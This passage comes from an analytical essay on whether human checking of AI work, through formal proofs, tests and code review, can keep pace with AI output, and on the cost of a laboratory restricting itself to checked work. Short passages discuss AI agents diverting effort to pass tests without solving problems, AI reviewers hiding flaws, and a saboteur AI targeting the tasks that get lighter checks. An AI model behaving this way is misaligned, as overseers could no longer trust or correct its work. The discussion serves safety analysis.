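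By late November, nobody appeared to have published a count of how many of the other results mathematicians had confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs, which were the majority, would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one of the seven had a formal proof. He said mathematicians would take time to accept the results.

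thezvi argues that the checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. There is something to this, but it depends on people reading the manuscripts closely, and many are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Asking another AI isn't a reliable shortcut either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes showing some of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, which dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". If the result is correct, a laboratory that trusted the older model would have discarded a major theorem.

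Even a correct formal proof may teach people very little. Mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that "the paper is not written for humans". A laboratory can use the result if it only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not yet if its staff must understand why. A better prover may not help with that unless it also explains its proofs better.

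### Tests as a cheaper check

Most software is never formally proved correct. Instead, developers run the program on some chosen inputs and compare its output with what they expected. Tests take little effort, an AI can write thousands of them, and nobody has to define correct behaviour for every possible input. But a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, and trying all of them at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Tests therefore leave most inputs unchecked, and a program can pass them all and still be wrong. One stage of the seL4 proof uncovered 160 bugs in the code, of which testing had found only 16.

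Tests work best when people already agree on what the program should do. Moving a program to another programming language is a good example, because the new version should behave like the old one. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner published an account of moving Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Most of Bun's tests are written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can run against either version. They still miss any behaviour that users rely on but nobody wrote a test for. A new product has no older version, so somebody has to decide what it should do before tests can help.

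Faulty tests can also reject good programs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

Faults like these matter more as models improve. Suppose the faulty tests reject every correct solution to those 82 problems, and a weak model writes correct programs for 40% of all the problems, spread evenly. It loses about 7 percentage points to the faulty tests, which is hard to notice among its own mistakes. A model that solves every problem loses 16 points, and the faulty tests account for all its recorded failures. The loss in percentage points more than doubles, but as a fraction of correct programs it stays at 16%. However, people can repair a faulty test once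 they notice the problem, unlike a gap between two systems' abilities.

### Who checks the statement?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether the statement is the one they meant to prove. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim was true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model used the correct factors without mentioning the correction, and Lean accepted the result. That did not confirm the original argument, which was still wrong.

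The Lean code for Navier–Stokes also differs from the written proof. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found a different bound, proved by a substantially different argument. They say the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but make no claim about whether that proof is correct. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution.

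How much this matters depends on what people want to use. Someone who only needs the final theorem can ignore the manuscript and read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Someone who wants to use the lemmas or learn the method needs every part of the text to match the code. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that people will usually struggle to tell what a theorem says.

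But even the final theorem can be misleading. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. After the committee released the Lean code, a critic argued in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof. According to the critic, the proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties the problem requires. If the critic is right, the Lean proof could be flawless and still not settle the part of the problem that OpenAI said it did.

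A later post by the same critic, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material as mainly checking that the Lean code matches the claims made in words. So even after a machine had checked the proof, specialists had to spend time working out what the proof showed.

### Does the remaining human task grow?

When machines check the proofs, a more capable AI shouldn't create more work for people as long as the question stays fixed. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem was written in 2000, and a person needs the same amount of time to compare a formal statement with it whether the proof has 166 pages or a million.

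More capable systems will also take on larger questions, however. The specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the program itself, and a program that does more needs a longer specification. The 2015 study roughly suggests how the human share might change. If proof length grows with the square of the size of the claim, a claim ten times as large has a proof 100 times as long. People would then have ten times as much to read, but only a tenth as much per line of proof. The human part of the cost would rise when measured as a difference and fall when measured as a fraction. But this pattern comes from human-written software proofs, and the work of reading could grow faster than the number of definitions if people have to consider how the definitions interact.

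An AI may also choose its own questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems it solved in October, because those problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. People have no older description of such a problem to compare with the formal statement, so they have to decide what it means and whether it matters. They can also overlook the value of a result. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, outside researchers noticed in December that one of OpenAI's proofs settled a harder problem about the complexity of circuits than the one the model had been given.

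AI can help people check statements too. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between the Navier–Stokes lemma and its Lean version, and in under four minutes it pointed out the difference between four derivatives and five. People then only needed to compare two short passages. A search that finds no mismatch is weaker evidence, especially if the AI might deliberately hide one. Writing good specifications was also hard for models in 2025, when o4-mini, the best model on the VERINA benchmark, wrote specifications that were both sound and complete for only 51% of the tasks.

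Some goals have no formal statement to check. Each generation of models might make it cheaper to prove that the particle accelerator's beam stays inside the pipe, but engineers would still have to measure the real magnets, and physicists would still have to decide which experiments the machine should make possible. A better prover saves them little of that work. If proofs get cheap enough, that work could account for most of the laboratory's spending.

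## What happens when output becomes cheap and human review does not?

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days to design a magnet for its accelerator, and people spend 10 of those days reviewing the design. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, and even faster AI can't shorten it below the 10 days people spend on review.

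In general, if people must review a share f of the work and AI speeds up the rest s times:

total speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. With f at 10%, the total speed-up is 5.3 at s = 10 and 9.2 at s = 100, and it can never exceed 10. An unrestricted laboratory that let AI do the reviewing too would be 10 or 100 times as fast, so the restricted laboratory loses 47% of the available speed at s = 10 and 91% at s = 100. The table gives the restricted laboratory's total speed-up for this and smaller values of f, with the fraction of speed lost in brackets.

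| Share that people review | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 (47%) | 9.2 (91%) | 9.9 (99%) |
| 1% | 9.2 (8%) | 50 (50%) | 91 (91%) |
| 0.1% | 9.9 (1%) | 91 (9%) | 500 (50%) |

The loss reaches one half when s is just above 1/f. To keep the loss from growing, the laboratory has to reduce f about as fast as AI speeds up. It could also split each review among more people, which would remove some of the delay, but its spending on reviewers would then rise with its output.

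### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this imbalance. Each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The first is:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Difficulty depends on how many hard-to-measure things affect the result, and knowledge includes both public science and a firm's private data. Doubling computing power halves the cost, and doubling knowledge as well halves it again. The cost to verify depends on people:

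cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether backing a company was a good idea. Catalini and his colleagues count the whole wait toward the cost of checking, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. Experience helps experts foresee outcomes, but it also raises their pay. If a more experienced expert checks twice as fast for three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

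In the model, firms automate a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage. A task is verifiable when checking it costs less than the task justifies spending. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are automated minus the share that are verifiable. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The share of tasks at risk can be larger than the gap, because some verifiable tasks may not be automated. If only 40% of tasks are both automated and verifiable, another 20% are automated but not verifiable.

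Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power and knowledge grow much faster than human expertise. Automation could also make expertise scarcer, because experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them and junior staff lose the routine work they used to learn from.

When output becomes cheap but human review remains expensive, firms have a reason to use unchecked work. Skipping review saves them money immediately, other people bear part of the risk, and competitors may be skipping it too. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that companies now produce more code than anyone can realistically review line by line, and often ship it anyway.

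### Does human checking have to stay slow?

The formula for the cost to verify doesn't include computing power, so faster AI can't directly lower that cost. The gap widens partly because of that choice. Catalini and his colleagues discuss ways to lower the cost, such as tools that make an AI's behaviour easier to inspect and simulations where people can practise checking.

They also count a check as execution rather than verification once a machine can measure the result, as with an automatic test of a program. Human verification therefore stays slow almost by definition, because any part that a machine takes over no longer counts as verification. The restriction cost depends on how much checking is left for people, and tests and formal proofs have already removed some of it.

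The gap between the share of tasks AI can do and the share people can verify stops widening once AI can do every task, unless people become able to verify fewer of them. If the training of new experts did not break down, the share of tasks closed off to a restricted economy would therefore level off.

Human judgement is also a looser limit in the model than Catalini and his colleagues suggest when they describe economic value as strictly capped by verification. Their production formula multiplies human judgement by measurable work, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. If judgement has a weight of 10%, a hundredfold increase in measurable work that people can verify multiplies the combined amount of labour by 63. The speed-up formula gives only 9.2 for similar numbers, because in that formula extra AI work can't make up for scarce review.

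We can't use the model to estimate how much a restricted system loses, because it assigns no real value to unverified work, even when that work is good. It is more useful for explaining why firms may drop the restriction.

### How much checking do owners buy?

Suppose an accident would cost each of 100 firms $1 billion, and any one firm could pay $1 million for checks that reduce the chance of that accident by 0.01 percentage points. The checks would reduce that firm's own expected losses by only $100,000, so it won't buy them, even though they would reduce the 100 firms' combined expected losses by $10 million.

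*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a narrower conclusion than this example, which suggests that owners will always buy too little verification. In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. Each agent values both its firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. As the agents divert more capacity in total, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Each owner ignores its own small effect on that risk.

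In one version of the model, owners can pay for verification that makes diverting capacity less attractive to their agents. If every firm verifies more but keeps the same AI capacity, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable. This gives the agents a new reason to divert capacity, which partly cancels the benefit of verification and may leave people no better off.

However, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make owners better off by reducing their shared risk without sacrificing useful production. In that case, owners are buying too little verification for the AI capacity they install. This doesn't mean that every increase in verification would help.

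Pinter's kind of verification discourages agents from misusing resources, which is only part of what a checker does. It is also unclear how much the result matters in practice. Pinter asked several language models for plausible inputs, and their central estimates implied that agents divert about 1% to 7% of capacity, but Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

### A company that doubled its output

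In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before adding it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

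The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. It estimated that by April 2026, AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. The unadjusted average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

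The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

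The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This somewhat supports the assumption that careful human checking stays slow even when reviewers have plenty of AI tools. But comments are an imperfect measure of care, because a reviewer can read a good change carefully and have nothing to say.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much output the restriction would sacrifice. Suppose the company had insisted on written comments for 39% of pull requests, as before, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they actually did. The company would then have had to accept 46% fewer pull requests. Reviewers might have commented on more if the company had required it, so the true loss could be smaller.

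The share of pull requests merged declined gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Neither measure shows a collapse in quality, but both miss bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The share that undid earlier changes can also fall simply because the total number of pull requests is growing.

He and colleagues conclude that human attention became the bottleneck. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author. The company still reached its target because it let AI do much of the reviewing. Careful human review was scarce, and it would have held the company back much more if managers had insisted on it.

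Evidence from other projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests written by AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because they were smaller and better defined. Pull requests from four of the five agents also received more comments. Some of the speed may come from skipping review, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

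*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers were spreading about the same amount of commentary, or slightly more, over nearly three times as much code. That is close to what happened at the software company.

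### From code to finished products

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, including records of their AI use. It compares developers who started using AI tools with similar developers over time. Autocomplete raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

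Much less of the gain reached users. For conversational assistants, Quartz reports that lines of code increased by 741%, code submitted for review by 65% and finished releases by 20%.

Most of the gain had disappeared before colleagues saw the code. Developers may have spent time checking and discarding what the AI wrote, which is also human review. The AI may also have written more lines to do the same job. Formal review can explain at most the smaller drop from submissions to releases, and that stage also includes other steps, such as deciding what to release.

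Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in general and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms increase their use of AI relative to people by only about 2.5%. At an elasticity of zero, firms would always use the two in fixed proportions. In the Catalini model, the elasticity between human judgement and measurable work is 1, so software may depend on people more heavily than that model implies.

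Even with faster review, demand could still limit the gains. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't. If people already have enough apps, a company that skips review to release more may gain very little.

### Research that failed its review

In research, the quality of the AI's work may become the bottleneck before reviewers' time does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

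They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

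Faster reviewers wouldn't have improved these papers, so human review was not the bottleneck in producing good research. But expert grading took days, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues could include only two papers in their study. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models. If those models produce more papers that deserve serious attention, the time experts need to judge them will matter more.

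### Reducing the share that people review

Checking a random sample is the simplest way to reduce f. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without asking an AI for the answers. If they couldn't, they would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could.

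If a fraction p of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, and when p is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much work the laboratory produces. If output grows a hundredfold and the failure rate stays the same, the share that people have to audit falls a hundredfold, which is about what the speed-up formula requires.

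But everything outside the sample goes into use unchecked. If one piece of work in 1,000 is faulty, it takes about 4,600 audits to have a 99% chance of finding a fault. If an AI has sabotaged a single piece out of 10,000, 17 audits have a 0.17% chance of including it. Sampling can reveal that researchers have widely stopped understanding their work, but it can't ensure that a laboratory uses only strategies that somebody has checked. Understanding a strategy also doesn't guarantee that it is good. Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company.

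AI reviewers can cut f much further, because they speed up along with the systems they review. Some developers already rely on them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read the first one's output. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

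Catalini and his colleagues warn that using AI to review AI output creates false confidence, because AI systems can share blind spots. Bodkin and his colleagues say AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. A laboratory that accepts work because an AI reviewer approved it depends on that reviewer being both honest and able to spot flaws.

Using AI reviewers only to reject work is safer, because a mistaken rejection loses a good paper but doesn't let a bad one through. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. If AI reviewers correctly discarded nine papers in ten, experts would have a tenth as many to read. However, this saving shrinks as AI improves, because more papers will deserve a human reader.

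A laboratory can also keep strict checks for its riskiest tasks, as Gooen suggests. It could work out which tasks are critical, such as developing a frontier model or moving a large company's database, and design its work so that few are. Companies do something similar when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account directly and make everyone else send them requests.

Gooen's estimate that this adds about 10% to the total cost is for more careful AI systems, whose price can fall with other computing prices. If people have to do the strict checks, the last row of the first table applies. Human review equal to 0.1% of the original work reduces the available speed by 9% when AI is 100 times as fast, and by 50% when it is 1,000 times as fast.

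The laboratory gives up close scrutiny of everything it classes as routine, whoever does the strict checks. In AI research, a small change to the training data could matter more than a decision that everyone recognised as important. An AI that wanted to cause harm, and knew which tasks got the strict checks, would have good reason to do so in the other tasks.

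## Does a slower, checked research programme fall further behind each year?

Delays in ordinary projects usually add up. A laboratory that spends an extra month reviewing each of ten magnets finishes ten months late. In AI research, delays may compound, because each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. A laboratory that checks every strategy would work with weaker AI assistants than its unrestricted rival, so a small delay could grow into a large gap in capability.

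To see when this happens, let A be the capability of a laboratory's best AI system, and suppose it grows at the rate

dA/dt = sA^φ

Here s stands for everything that drives research apart from the AI itself, mainly staff and computing power. The exponent φ describes how a laboratory's existing capability affects further progress. Better AI can do more of the research, but the easy discoveries run out. If φ is 0, these two effects cancel out and capability grows by the same amount every year. If φ is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year.

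Checking reduces the restricted laboratory's research speed from s to (1 − τ)s, where τ is the slowdown fraction. At τ = 0.2, the laboratory does in a year what its rival does in 9.6 months.

### Three kinds of growth

For any φ other than 1, adding up the growth from a starting capability A₀ gives

A^(1 − φ) = A₀^(1 − φ) + (1 − φ)st

When φ is below 1, the starting capability eventually stops mattering, and A becomes proportional to (st)^(1/(1 − φ)). Putting (1 − τ)s in place of s and dividing one result by the other gives the long-run ratio of restricted to unrestricted capability:

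(1 − τ)^(1/(1 − φ))

With τ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, this is 0.8², or 0.64, so the restricted laboratory ends up with 36% less capability than its rival. The absolute gap keeps growing, but it stays at 36% of the rival's capability. The percentage holds steady because the rival, being further ahead, is working on harder problems, and its extra capability doesn't fully make up for that.

When φ is exactly 1, nothing slows the unrestricted laboratory down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, task length doubles three times a year at the unrestricted laboratory and 2.4 times a year at the restricted one. Suppose both start with systems that can do tasks that take a person two hours. After three years, the unrestricted laboratory's systems can do 1,024-hour tasks and the restricted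 laboratory's can do 294-hour tasks.

When φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with capability, so the laboratory that is ahead also accelerates more. The equation predicts that capability becomes infinite at a fixed date. No real quantity does that, so the equation must stop applying before then, but the gap widens faster and faster for as long as it applies.

The table gives the ratio of restricted to unrestricted capability for τ = 0.2. In each case the unrestricted laboratory starts at one doubling every four months.

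| φ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | falls towards 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.06 | reaches 0 after 4.8 years |

In all three rows, the restricted laboratory after three years is where its rival was 7.2 months earlier. This delay is the same whatever φ is. The exponent only determines how much capability the rival gained in those months.

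This makes months a safer unit than percentages. φ also depends on how we measure capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index can rise by a steady number of points a year while the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, so φ would be 0 measured by the index and 1 measured by task length.

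### Growing budgets

The table also assumes that s stays fixed, but AI companies have been hiring staff and buying chips quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and that the total number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold.

Suppose s triples every year at both laboratories. At τ = 0.2, the restricted laboratory needs 25% more staff and computing power to match its rival's pace, and s grows by that much in 2.4 months. The delay is therefore about 1.6 months after one year and 2.3 months after three, and it never exceeds 2.4 months. With a fixed budget, the delay would be 7.2 months after three years.

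We can't tell from the trend in capability alone whether the restricted laboratory will keep falling further behind. Steady doubling every four months could mean that φ is 1, or that φ is lower and growing budgets make up for it. If φ is 1 and budgets stay fixed, the restricted laboratory has 29% of its rival's capability after three years, and the ratio keeps falling. If φ is below 1 and budgets triple every year, the ratio settles at about 66%.

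I think the assumption of growing budgets fits the past few years better, but budgets may not keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that power supplies, capital or the size of the economy may eventually limit the growth of computing power. A restricted laboratory may also struggle to match its rival's spending, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power.

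### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. In their model, A stands for algorithmic efficiency instead of capability, so A doubles if a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. They ask how much a 1% increase in A raises the rate at which researchers improve it further, with outside inputs held fixed. Progress slows down if that rate rises by less than 1% and accelerates if it rises by more.

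Part of the feedback runs through the AI systems themselves: more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research, which produces more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate each link:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so in the long run 1% more effort seems to yield about 1% more efficiency.
- Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index.
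- For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

The last link is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the benefit per point has been rising, so the average may understate the current value.

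If the pace of discovery also rises in proportion to research effort, 9% per point corresponds to a φ of about 0.6 for algorithmic efficiency. At τ = 0.2, the restricted laboratory would settle at 57% of its rival's efficiency. That gap is equivalent to about 3.6 points on the Epoch index, less than a quarter of the difference between those two Claude models.

Two of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

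Newer evidence makes an acceleration look more likely. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main finding, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this.

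Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is compatible with Anthropic's own finding in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's research pace, although METR and Anthropic used different measures.

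METR cautions that the index may overstate real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

Even if the pace did double, φ could still be below 1. Coding assistants might have made researchers twice as fast and then given no further speed-up, which would raise s only once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction in a similar model, where progress can be rapid without amplifying itself and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently caused by reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

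thezvi draws a darker conclusion from METR's report. He says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR itself saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this one.

Other measures of AI's help are harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Most of the extra code from the software developers in the last section never became finished releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports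 that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

### Does checking weaken the feedback?

We have assumed so far that checking lowers s but doesn't change φ. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, changes in baseline research productivity work this way, speeding up or slowing down progress without affecting whether it amplifies itself. But checking could also weaken the feedback. If human review is a fixed share of the work, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research, so the restricted laboratory would have a lower φ than its rival. It could then fall further behind every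 year, even if checking slowed it very little at first.

How much this matters depends on which research AI speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with work that takes many, such as designing new model architectures. A program can measure whether a model runs faster, so a restricted laboratory could use nearly all of those improvements. The strongest feedback may therefore come from the work that checking slows down least.

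Progress of that kind may also stall, because any part of training that AI doesn't improve limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. If that is right, the unrestricted laboratory advances quickly at first and then slows, and the restricted laboratory can follow a few months behind.

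### How long does a lead last?

A laboratory that starts ahead can go more slowly for a while without being overtaken. Suppose a restricted leader is four months ahead of an unrestricted follower, meaning the follower needs four months to reach the leader's present capability. If the two would otherwise move at the same pace and s is fixed, the leader loses τ months of its lead every month. At τ = 0.2, the follower catches up after 20 months.

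But τ, the fraction of the laboratory's research speed lost to checking, may rise as AI systems become harder to check. If τ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a month, the leader has lost 0.2t + 0.025t² months of its lead after t months. After about nine months, it has lost four months of its lead, and τ is about 0.66. The table compares different starting values.

| τ at the start | Caught after, if τ stays fixed | Caught after, if τ rises by 0.05 a month |
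|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 months | 12 months |
| 0.1 | 40 months | 11 months |
| 0.2 | 20 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 6 months |

Starting at 0.05 instead of 0.2 gives the leader another five years if τ stays fixed, but less than three months if τ rises. A laboratory deciding whether to check its strategies should therefore care more about how the burden of checking will change than about how large it is now.

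Nobody has measured τ at a real laboratory. The closest figure comes from Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company put 6 to 12% of its computing resources into safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. If research slowed by the same percentages, a four-month lead would last between 33 and 67 months. Research also needs people, so losing 12% of the computing power probably slows it by less than 12%. But the figure leaves out staff time, and monitoring AI agents for bad behaviour is a much looser restriction than using only checked strategies.

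Faster progress shortens a lead even if τ doesn't change. If both laboratories doubled their speed, the follower would cover four months of progress in two months, and at τ = 0.2 it would catch up after 10 months instead of 20. METR's finding suggests that something like this may be happening, at least at one company.

Growing budgets help the leader. If staff and computing power triple every year at both laboratories, and the follower reaches each level four months after the leader, a constant τ of 0.2 delays the leader by at most 2.4 months. Its lead shrinks to about 1.6 months at worst.

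### Restricting for a while

With fixed budgets, the delay from a temporary restriction stops growing when the restriction ends. Six months at τ = 0.2, for example, sets a laboratory back by 1.2 months. If φ is below 1, the laboratory then gradually closes the percentage gap between its capability and what it would have had without the restriction. If φ is exactly 1 and capability doubles every four months, the laboratory stays at about 81% of that level. If φ is above 1, the percentage gap keeps growing even after the laboratory stops checking.

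Carlsmith gives a reason to accept a temporary loss. In an earlier essay in the same series as his piece on automating alignment research, he distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, from its safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range and makes a given level of capability easier to reach safely. In the growth model, work on checking today can lower τ later.

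Suppose a laboratory could either stay at τ = 0.2 indefinitely, or accept τ = 0.5 for six months while it develops better ways of checking and then continue at 0.1. After two years it has lost 4.8 months under either plan, and from then on its total loss is smaller under the second. But if the laboratory started with a four-month lead, its rival catches up after 20 months under the first plan and after 16 under the second, before the better methods have made up for the time lost developing them. If the new methods lowered τ to 0.05 instead, the lead would last 26 months and developing them would be worthwhile.

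The case for a temporary restriction is therefore strongest when safety research can greatly reduce the resources needed for checking before the lead runs out. A temporary restriction also fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that the safety tax will peak and then fall. Carlsmith describes several intermediate goals that a period of restraint could serve, including safe access to AI systems that do alignment research and new ways to formally verify that an AI system is safe.

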